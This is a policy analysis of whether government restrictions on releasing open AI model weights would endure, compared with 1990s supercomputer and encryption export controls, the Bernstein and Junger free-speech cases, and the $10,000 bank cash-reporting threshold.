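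A simple formula shows roughly how weak this evidence is. Suppose that in 2023 a developer considered every yearly risk of a restriction from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After n years without a restriction, the chance of another m years without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 3 and m = 5, that is 4/9, or about 44 per cent, which is slightly too low for the developer to invest. The formula treats all years alike, so it probably understates the risk in later years, because open models were well behind the abilities that worried officials for most of this period, but by late 2026 they no longer clearly were.

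People who want lasting restrictions also have little reason to be satisfied. The control on closed weights ended before most companies had to comply with it, and the order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. By the end of 2026, only a voluntary review remained, which a later president could cancel on their first day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

A change of president explains only some of these reversals. The same administration praised open models in 2025 and considered limits on Chinese ones within the year. It disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June 2026 and required a licence on 12 June. Even a developer who had predicted the 2024 election result and read every document the winner published would not have foreseen the 12 June letter.

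Acting quickly helps if a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department cut off Mythos 5 with one letter, whereas California's Legislature would have to pass a bill before the state could stop any release under SB 53. But the letter worked because Anthropic could switch its models off. If the jailbreak had been in an open model already on thousands of private machines, Lutnick could not have written to anyone able to withdraw it.

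## Export limits on supercomputers, 1990s to 2006

In the 1990s and early 2000s, American firms needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to much of the world. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons programmes without stopping trade in ordinary computers. This is the closest older parallel to a threshold for open models, because ordinary computers became faster every year and kept reaching the limit. Presidents repeatedly raised the limit, while Congress tried to slow the increases.

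### The unit and the four tiers

The Commerce Department measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. This is a rate, unlike the FLOP thresholds in AI laws, which count total operations. A higher MTOPS figure meant more raw speed but did not show how well a machine would do a particular job, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

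In January 1996 President Bill Clinton's administration sorted countries into four tiers. Firms needed no licence to sell to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The rules essentially banned sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

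Most of the argument was about tier 3. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), traces the tier 3 limits from 1992, before the tiers existed.

| Date set | Licence limit for China and Russia, in MTOPS | Who set it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Commerce Department under George H. W. Bush | To define a high-performance computer |
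| 1994 | 1,500 | Clinton administration | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Clinton administration | Slower machines were, or soon would be, too common to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Clinton | Rapid progress in computer chips |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Clinton | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Clinton | The same |
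| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton | Better technology, a mass market and foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | George W. Bush | Servers with 32 processors would soon be common |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | George W. Bush | Foreign supply and a more accurate measure |

### Why presidents raised the limit

In 1996 the government relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The government did not claim that faster computers had become harmless. GAO found that the study gave no empirical evidence for its conclusions. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the government had requested this. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when their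 own study had concluded that machines twice as fast could not be controlled.

In May 1999 a House Select Committee reported that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It added that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could be used for this, though a country didn't need them to design a warhead. Two months later Clinton raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS. His report to Congress conceded that computers at every speed had military uses, so no limit could separate dangerous machines from safe ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists some uses of the machines that the increase freed from control, such as designing strike aircraft and developing sensors to find submarines.

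President Bush's 2002 increase in the export limit began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. His report to Congress named ten companies that were supposed to sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

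Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts when the limit was 28,000. GAO called the control system ineffective, and government and industry experts told the agency that MTOPS was an outdated measure. However, a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer.

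In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted a new unit called weighted teraflops, and President Bush did the same in February 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the new limit freed from licensing all but one of 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002. Officials loosened the limit when they changed the unit, but they could also tighten a limit this way, and outsiders would struggle to notice because they could not directly compare the old and new figures.

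### The waiting period in the 1998 defence act

After the 1996 increase, exporters shipped computers to Russia and China without a licence, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

The relevant sections, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department passed the notice to other agencies, and if any objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

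The president could set a new notice level only after reporting to Congress on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect after a waiting period, originally 180 days. An act of Congress cut this to 60 days for reports submitted from 30 October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the cut as being from 120 days, but that was the wait for removing a country from tier 3, which the act left unchanged.

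The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) confirms both waits before a new notice level took effect. The first lasted about 180 days from a report dated 31 August 2000, and the second lasted 60 days from a report dated 19 January 2001.

| President's report to Congress | Change in the notice level, in MTOPS | Date it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 1999 | 2,000 to 6,500 | January 2000 |
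| 15 February 2000 | 6,500 to 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| 31 August 2000 | 12,500 to 28,000 | 28 February 2001 |
| 19 January 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |

In July 1999 Clinton could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers at once, but the notice level had to stay at 2,000 MTOPS until January. By October, AMD and Motorola had introduced single processors rated at 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS. A firm selling a computer with one of these chips to an ordinary Chinese business didn't need a licence, but the supercomputer export rules still required it to notify the government and wait ten days.

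By the time the third increase raised the notice level to 28,000, Clinton had already announced a level of 85,000 and left office. The 28,000 level lasted 20 days.

The length of the wait mattered because computers kept getting faster. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 26 per cent faster during a six-month wait, but only about 8 per cent faster during a two-month one. If a president set a new level 20 per cent above the speed of ordinary machines, those machines would overtake it before the six-month wait ended.

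### How strongly the act bound presidents

Besides delaying increases, the act required Clinton to keep controls that he wanted to end altogether. In January 2001 he said that no meaningful standard for them existed, and he recommended that the next administration seek the act's repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. The act was still in force in June 2017, when President Donald Trump delegated his duties under it to the Commerce Secretary.

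By then the act had lasted almost 20 years. Any later Congress could have repealed it, but its supporters only had to keep opponents from assembling a majority. A law limiting restrictions on open models would have the same advantage, though a majority alarmed by a recent attack might be easier to assemble than one that wanted to help computer exporters.

The duty to justify each increase was much less effective. In 1999 GAO found that Clinton's report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of how military uses of the newly freed machines would affect national security. It also found gaps in the presidents' reports in 2000, 2002 and 2006. The increases took effect anyway, because the act required a report but not Congress's approval.

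Escape clauses for open models would likewise protect developers poorly if officials could publish inadequate evidence and keep the restrictions anyway. A court or some other body would need the power to reject that evidence.

### Whether the limit really loosened

The licence limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. This is strong evidence that technical thresholds can loosen as well as tighten, but part of the rise only kept pace with technology. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. If officials had never raised the limit, the export controls on supercomputers would have covered ordinary desktop computers.

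The limit also rose relative to the speed of ordinary computers, at least in the later years. In October 1999 the civilian limit for China was about five times the speed of Motorola's new chip. By 2004 it was about 16 times the speed of a fast desktop. Exporters could therefore sell more advanced kinds of machine, as well as newer versions of the kind they already sold.

But the rules did tighten once, in 1997, less than two years after the tiers began. Congress added the notices, the ten-day wait and the checks after delivery at the 2,000-MTOPS threshold, where exporters already had to keep records and report sales. It left the civilian licence limit at 7,000 MTOPS. A firm that had planned to sell 5,000-MTOPS computers to Chinese businesses under the 1996 rules now faced all three new requirements. Developers covered by California's SB 53 face a similar risk, because lawmakers could add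 requirements at the law's existing threshold.

The new burden was fairly light for most exporters. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries. GAO counted only 141 that needed a licence even though they were slow enough for civilian buyers to get without one, which was usually a sign of a possible military or weapons connection. India was an exception, with 79 of its 113 computers in that group.

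### Which changes the act made harder

The act made it harder to relax the rules than to tighten them. A president could add a country to tier 3 immediately but had to wait 120 days to remove one, and could not remove Russia or China at all. The rules also became stricter in practice when left unchanged, because each year more ordinary computers exceeded the notice level.

Developers of open models therefore can't assume that a rule limiting officials' discretion will help them. If ordinary models take more and more computing to train, a fixed compute threshold will cover more of them every year, even if officials never change it. Developers would be better off with a threshold that is easy to raise and hard to lower, the reverse of what Congress enacted in 1997.

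Requiring officials to wait six months before lowering a threshold for open models would have a drawback too. Six months is within AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tests. If officials saw a dangerous new ability in a closed model and began the process that day, an open model might have the same ability before the lower threshold took effect. The 1997 wait had no comparable drawback, because it delayed only the sale of more computers.

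### Counting machines and copying weights

Governments can count computers and sometimes recover them, but no government could do either with published model weights. GAO could report how many high-performance computers the United States had approved for each country, and how fast they were. American officials discovered a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute and got it back in November 1997. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move IBM computers out of its weapons laboratory.

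Even so, officials often lost track of computers. China allowed no checks after delivery until 1998, and by January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Inspectors could confirm where a machine was but not what its owner used it for. The House committee's *Concerns Over High Performance Computer* found that some companies had given incomplete records or named resellers as the final users. Despite these gaps, officials could still hope to slow down a weapons programme by blocking its next purchase, which they cannot do with an AI model once its developer has published the weights.

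The exporters also had unusual political strength. They included IBM, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and could promise jobs and exports in return for a higher limit. Developers of open models also have powerful allies, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but a university or start-up that publishes weights cannot lobby on that scale. Computer makers also had a common interest in raising the limit, while AI companies are more divided because some sell closed models.

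Exporters of encryption software, who faced separate controls in the same years, could also argue in court that publishing code was protected speech.

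## Export limits on encryption and the free-speech defence

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of this software because foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use it to hide from American intelligence. Officials based the limits on key length and had lifted most of them by the end of 2000. Meanwhile, two academics were suing the government for the right to publish encryption code. Several judges accepted that such code can be free speech, and developers of open models may make the same argument about their weights.

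### From 40 bits to keys of any length

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. With 16 more bits, a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for 56 bits. Each doubling of computer speed cancels out the protection added by one bit. Under a fixed 40-bit limit, the protection American firms could offer foreign customers therefore shrank every year as computers got faster.

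The State Department originally controlled encryption as a munition. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved civilian products to the bureau's parent, the Commerce Department. Firms could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a review that might take only a week. They could export 56-bit products if they committed to key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read a message without the user's cooperation or knowledge, and showed every six months that they were keeping to their plans for it. According to IEEE (1996), products with key recovery would face no limit on key length, and Americans could still use any encryption within the United States.

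The 56-bit offer was due to end on 31 December 1998. In a rule dated that day, the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the key-recovery plans and the six-month reviews. It also eased sales to insurers, health users and online merchants. The Bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then freed most other products.

| Date of rule | What firms could export without an individual licence | Main conditions |
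|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | A one-time review |
| December 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys | A key-recovery plan; offer open until the end of 1998 |
| December 1998 | Products with 56-bit keys | A technical review, but no plan |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length | A technical review; many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence |
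| January 2000 | Published source code, free of royalties | Notice to the government, but no review |
| October 2000 | Products with keys of any length, for buyers in the EU and eight other countries | No 30-day wait, and no separate treatment of governments |

From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code (the text of a program as people write it) online if they told the government where to find it by the time they posted it. Exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea remained illegal, but posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to those countries.

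The export regulations normally exempt publicly available software, but the Clinton administration's 1996 rule removed that exemption for encryption software. President Clinton also declared that exports could do harm even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that courts could not review the facts about foreign supply without exposing classified information. Developers of open models should worry that a later president could try to do the same for weights.

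### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence to export the source code, a paper about the method and even a set of instructions in English. After he sued, it dropped the licence requirement for the paper.

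Bernstein argued that the rules violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that source code was speech and found the State Department's rules invalid. It reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997, but that order was on hold while the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the decision on narrower grounds. They compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that it let the government stop speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once an application reached the president, and no court could review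 a refusal. The majority stressed that much software is not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than speech, because most people who export it want to use it rather than discuss it.

The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ordered that a larger group of judges rehear the case and that the earlier opinion no longer stood. The government issued its new rules before the rehearing. Twelve days later, the larger group returned the case to the original three judges to consider the rules, as Bernstein's lawyer reported in *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (Cohn, 2000). In EFF's *Letter Brief*, Bernstein's side agreed that the case should go back to the district court because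 the new rules appeared to change its legal and factual context. His side conceded that the rules did not seem to affect his scientific work, but was still concerned about whether they were constitutional.

Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the district court dismissed his case in July 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury a court requires before it can hear a claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* attributes the case's end to the change in the rules and the failure of his later claims, though some accounts describe the case as settled.

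The second academic, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing code, but might need a licence to export an electronic copy. He lost in the district court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges on the Sixth Circuit appeals court unanimously reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They added that national security can outweigh this protection, but did not decide whether it did here. They sent the case back to the district court because the export rules had just changed.

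The only appeal ruling for either man that still stands held that source code is protected as speech, and it binds federal courts in just four states. Neither appeal court issued a final decision striking down the encryption controls. Officials made every change in the table themselves, and by doing so avoided a ruling that could have limited them in future.

### Why the relaxation lasted

The government probably made some of its concessions because it risked losing in court. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), an article by lawyers on FindLaw, predicted that the Ninth Circuit's ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to rethink their approach. Four months later the White House announced its new policy, at first planning to keep reviewing source code before export. Shari Steele, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,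 a digital rights group, complained that the announcement did not even acknowledge the court rulings. By January the government had dropped that review for published code, the kind at issue in both lawsuits.

But neither lawsuit required the government to lift export limits on commercial products, and it had begun doing that in 1998. Foreign competition better explains why it lifted them. In 1996 Clinton had refused to treat the availability of foreign encryption as a reason to loosen the controls. By January 2000 his administration was promising that if the European Union freed its own encryption trade, American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. That October the Commerce Department eased exports to EU members and eight other countries. The promise was easy to keep because the same administration was still in office and American exporters wanted the change.

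Businesses had also come to depend on strong encryption. The early exceptions went to banks, health organizations and online merchants, which needed to protect payments and records. Once they had built their systems around strong encryption, returning to 40-bit keys would have exposed their customers' data. Officials who restricted an open model that hospitals already use would face a similar problem.

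These businesses were also well organised. When the Bureau of Export Administration asked for comments on the 2000 rule, respondents included IBM, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Citigroup and a campaign group called Americans for Computer Privacy. Bernstein's case drew an unusually wide range of outside groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Association of Manufacturers and the conservative Free Congress Foundation.

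A single history cannot separate these causes, but court risk may have helped to free source code in 2000, while commercial reliance and lobbying probably did more to keep encryption free afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials had a strong reason to restrict encryption again, but the rule that the Commerce Department (2002) issued the following June kept and clarified the main exceptions. Bernstein's lawsuit ended in 2003 without a precedent that would have stopped officials from tightening the rules. Officials still didn't tighten them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed more published encryption software from the regulations.

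Governments have also used laws other than export rules to put pressure on encryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way in. More recently, the British government reportedly used its surveillance law to demand access to encrypted data stored with Apple. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. Officials could likewise leave open models free to publish but restrict the chips that developers need to train them.

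### Whether weights are speech

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 28 October 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech. Encryption source code had a fairly strong claim to be speech because people write it and other people read it. Nobody writes weights by hand, and even an expert can't read them the way a programmer reads code.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that publishing weights is not generally protected. It treats weights as instructions to a machine, much like object code. It also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, which is that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If an object were protected just because it conveys information about itself,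 the First Amendment would cover everything.

Rozenshtein was answering a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), which warned that the government might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) similarly argued that the amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Another article in Lawfare went further, arguing that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny, courts' most demanding test. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and that a less restrictive one would not be enough.

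One argument for protection depends on what people do with a model. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's answers are protected speech, although one of the first judges to consider the question doubted it. If they are, a government that keeps people from getting a model may restrict what they can write and read. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument, pointing out that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even though the game's object code is not itself protected. But he thinks most people don't need the weights, because they can use a model through its developer's service. That answer is weaker for a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company.

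The two sides differ partly over when a court should consider what the weights do. Rozenshtein would ask at the start whether the weights' function outweighs their expressive use, and if it does, the First Amendment usually does not apply. The Sixth Circuit first asked whether programmers use source code to express ideas, and considered the code's function only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Under that approach, researchers who publish weights so that others can study them would have a better chance of First Amendment protection, but they would still have to persuade a court that weights communicate ideas.

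A pending case may show how judges will treat other AI laws. The company xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reported that a district judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but thought xAI might eventually win on free-speech grounds, and that xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The case concerns forced disclosure, so even a victory for xAI would not establish a right to publish weights.

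The right would also help some developers more than others. A Chinese company publishing from China probably could not claim it, so Americans who wanted to share that company's models would have to sue in their own names.

### What protection would add

Even if courts decided that weights are speech, the government could still restrict some models. In 2001 another appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

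The government would have to give better reasons, though. Under the test in *Junger*, it must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly and materially reduce them. This is close to the promise that only dangerous models will be restricted, except that a judge would check whether officials had kept it. If officials blocked an American open model because it can find software flaws, but anyone could already download an equally capable one, the developer could argue that the block won't reduce the danger. The government would have a strong case if a model gave someone real help in making a virus more deadly and nothing comparable was public.

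A system that requires permission before publication would have to meet further conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the US Supreme Court held that a censor may delay speech only for a short, specified time, a court must review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. Judges disagree about whether every licensing system must meet the last condition. The Ninth Circuit also wanted clear limits on officials' discretion, since a court can't usefully review a decision if almost any reason would justify it.

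The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows what these conditions could change. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, under criteria the public had never seen. If the conditions had applied, officials might still have stopped access in an emergency, but they would soon have had to give a judge their evidence and explain how it met a published standard. They might well have lost if their only evidence was the narrow jailbreak that Anthropic described. But the order restricted access to hosted models, so it is uncertain whether a court would have treated it like a limit on publishing.

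Quick review is especially important for open models. Bernstein first asked for permission more than seven years before the government freed published source code from export limits. On AISI's cyber tests, leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones, so if a ruling took even a year, few people might still want the model by the time its developer won the right to publish it.

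Judicial review creates a safety risk, however. If a judge wrongly lifts a restriction, the weights spread and no later ruling can recall them, whereas a developer can appeal a wrongly upheld restriction and publish later. Judges might therefore leave a restriction in place while they examine the evidence, and a developer could lose months even in a case it eventually won. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts would require them. A legislature that did this could set the deadlines in advance and allow time for testing.

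### Why an advocate cannot grant this right

The government assured the Ninth Circuit that its officials would not use their licensing power to discriminate against particular ideas. The judges called this assurance "beside the point" because, in their view, unlimited discretion can make people censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. A developer who decides not to train an open model because officials might later restrict it is reacting to the same kind of power.

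A constitutional right limits that power no matter who holds it. A developer could challenge a restriction in court even if the agency head or new congressional majority behind it had never heard of Amodei's promise. Congress cannot remove the right with an ordinary statute. That takes a constitutional amendment, which normally needs the approval of two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states. Judges could narrow the right more easily by deciding that it does not cover weights or that national security outweighs it, but officials who wanted a restriction could not make that decision themselves.

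A promise from safety advocates cannot give developers a constitutional right to publish model weights. Judges decide whether the Constitution protects weights, and a developer with standing must bring the case. Advocates can file arguments supporting that developer, as many groups did in Bernstein's case. If officials withdraw the restriction before judges settle the question, as they did with published encryption code, it may remain open for the next developer.

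## The 10,000-dollar bank reporting threshold

Inflation has made a banking rule stricter in practice for more than 50 years, much as faster computers did to the 40-bit limit on encryption while officials left it unchanged. American banks must generally report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The figure dates from 1972, but $10,000 buys far less now, so the rule covers many transactions that would once have been too small to report. In 2025 a Treasury office also lowered the threshold to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border.

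### What inflation did to the figure

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks to handle their money. The Act let the Treasury Secretary decide which cash transactions must be reported, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 two years later, after consulting the public. *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (Koh, 2026), a Ninth Circuit opinion on the 2025 order, recounts this history. Each report includes the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation, and goes into a database that American and foreign law enforcement agencies can search.

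The American Bankers Association (2024), which lobbies for banks, traces the figure back further, to about 80 years ago, and argues that the original purpose was to identify unusually large transactions. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes the purpose as giving law enforcement highly useful information.

The consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 304.7 in 2023, so prices rose about 7.3-fold. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been $72,880 in 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). If prices have risen 3 per cent a year since then, the adjusted threshold would be about $80,000 in 2026, and today's $10,000 threshold would be equivalent to about $1,250 in 1972.

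Banks and other firms file far more reports than they used to. By April 1993 they had filed nearly 50 million in total (GAO, *Money Laundering*, 1994). They filed over 15 million in 2006 alone (GAO, *Bank Secrecy Act*, 2008) and about 21.5 million in 2025 (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). At the 2025 rate, they would file as many reports in under two and a half years as they did in all the years up to April 1993.

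A larger population and economy would have produced more reports even without inflation, but GAO estimated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Most of today's reports therefore concern transactions that, after adjusting for inflation, fall below the 1972 threshold.

If the Treasury had promised in 1972 never to lower the general reporting threshold, it could say today that it had kept its word. But inflation has made the rule cover much more. A bank must now report a customer who withdraws $15,000 to buy a used car, although a sum with the same purchasing power in 1972 would have been far below the threshold. In the earlier example about a developer of open models, the revision risk counted only decisions to lower or reinterpret a threshold. It would have missed this expansion, which happened without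 any such decision about the general threshold in over 50 years.

Which models a fixed compute threshold covers can change in the same way. The threshold covers more ordinary models as training runs grow, and misses more of the dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient.

Whether the policy has changed depends partly on what it was for. Bankers say it was meant to find unusually large transactions, in which case the threshold now serves that purpose poorly. If it was meant to help the police, extra reports might be welcome, provided that the police use them. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used the search portal of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects the reports, to access only about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

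### Proposals to raise it

The Treasury set the threshold by regulation and could raise it without Congress. In 1994 GAO concluded that banks could file far fewer reports without jeopardising law enforcement. GAO later cited a FinCEN estimate that doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut banks' reports by 65 per cent in 2018. The people GAO consulted disagreed about whether doubling it was a good idea.

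In March 2025, Representative Barry Loudermilk, a Republican from Georgia, introduced a bill that would force the Treasury to raise the $10,000 threshold. The version he offered in committee the following January, the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would give the Treasury 180 days to raise it to $30,000 and require an update every five years after that. The committee sent a version to the full House in March 2026, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1799* (2026) shows. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

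Even a $30,000 threshold would be worth well under half as much as the 1972 threshold after inflation. It would also keep losing value between updates, by about 14 per cent over five years if inflation ran at 3 per cent a year.

The administration seems willing to raise the $10,000 figure. In June 2026 the House committee complained that FinCEN had proposed new rules on money laundering without changing the thresholds. A month later, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the figure, and she said senior Treasury officials might do so, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements for banks.

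The support from both parties makes the long delay more striking. The rule became a little stricter each year that officials did nothing, and nobody had to defend that change in a vote.

### From $10,000 to $200

While the general threshold stayed the same, FinCEN used a separate power to lower it for particular businesses. Congress had created this power in 1988, after hearing that money launderers were keeping their transactions below $10,000. The Treasury can issue a "geographic targeting order" that requires businesses in a chosen area to report transactions above a lower amount, which it sets. It needs only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the extra reports are necessary to carry out the Act or prevent people from evading it, and doesn't have to declare an emergency. An order can last up to 180 days, and the Treasury can renew it.

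The Treasury originally described a narrow tool. In 1989 it said it would choose an area, which might be as small as a few city blocks, identify the affected institutions there and generally send them the order by certified or registered mail. The businesses would normally have to keep the order secret, because criminals who learned of it would go elsewhere.

FinCEN used the power much more broadly in March 2025. Its *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, home to more than a million people, to report cash transactions above $200, equivalent to about $26 in 1972. These businesses cash cheques, exchange currency, sell money orders and transfer money, often for people without bank accounts. Banks' reporting duties did not change, according to ABA Banking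 Journal's *FinCEN issues southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). As with the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, officials relied on a power they already had.

The stated reason was money laundering by Mexican drug cartels. On his first day back in office, President Trump had set up a process for designating cartels as terrorist organisations. The government designated eight groups the following month, six of them major Mexican cartels, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

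Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego shop in the area, usually has one person on duty. It had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, so it had never filed a report. Under the order it would have had to report at least 99 per cent of its transactions, which it estimated would take 14 or more extra hours of work a day. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, said that about half or more of the customers to whom she explained the new rule left. Some planned to use shops in other ZIP codes, and one such shop was a five-minute drive away.

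### What the courts stopped

Novedades sued the day after the order took effect, and a week later a federal judge blocked the order in its part of California. Bernstein waited much longer to win anything in his encryption case. Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Again Blocked From Enforcing Money Transfer Reports Rule* (2025) reports that another judge, in Texas, blocked the order for ten businesses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, a third judge later adopted the same reasoning but protected only the businesses named in the lawsuit before him.

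In July 2026 two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the California injunction. Koh, writing for the majority, concluded that FinCEN had probably issued a general rule and called it an order. The 1988 law allows only orders, which apply to specific parties based on facts about them. FinCEN had instead made policy for a whole category of businesses, and it should have let the public comment first.

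The majority also found that FinCEN had probably failed to consider what the order would cost the businesses. The government's only evidence to the contrary was an internal memo dated "March XX", which still contained tracked changes and blanks for the approval dates. The government's lawyer could not explain the missing date. The dissenting judge thought the lower court had accepted the claims of financial harm too easily and wanted it to reconsider them.

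This decision was preliminary, so the judges ruled only on which side was likely to win. They left open whether the order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Because the majority objected mainly to FinCEN's procedure, FinCEN could still try to adopt a lower threshold through a formal rule. *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026), an article by lawyers in Law360, says the ruling is unlikely to end FinCEN's focus on the cartels.

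By the time the Ninth Circuit ruled, the $200 order had been over for ten months, and FinCEN had replaced it twice.

| Order issued | Smallest cash transaction covered | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Above $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 2025 | $1,000 | The same areas, more of Texas and two Arizona counties |
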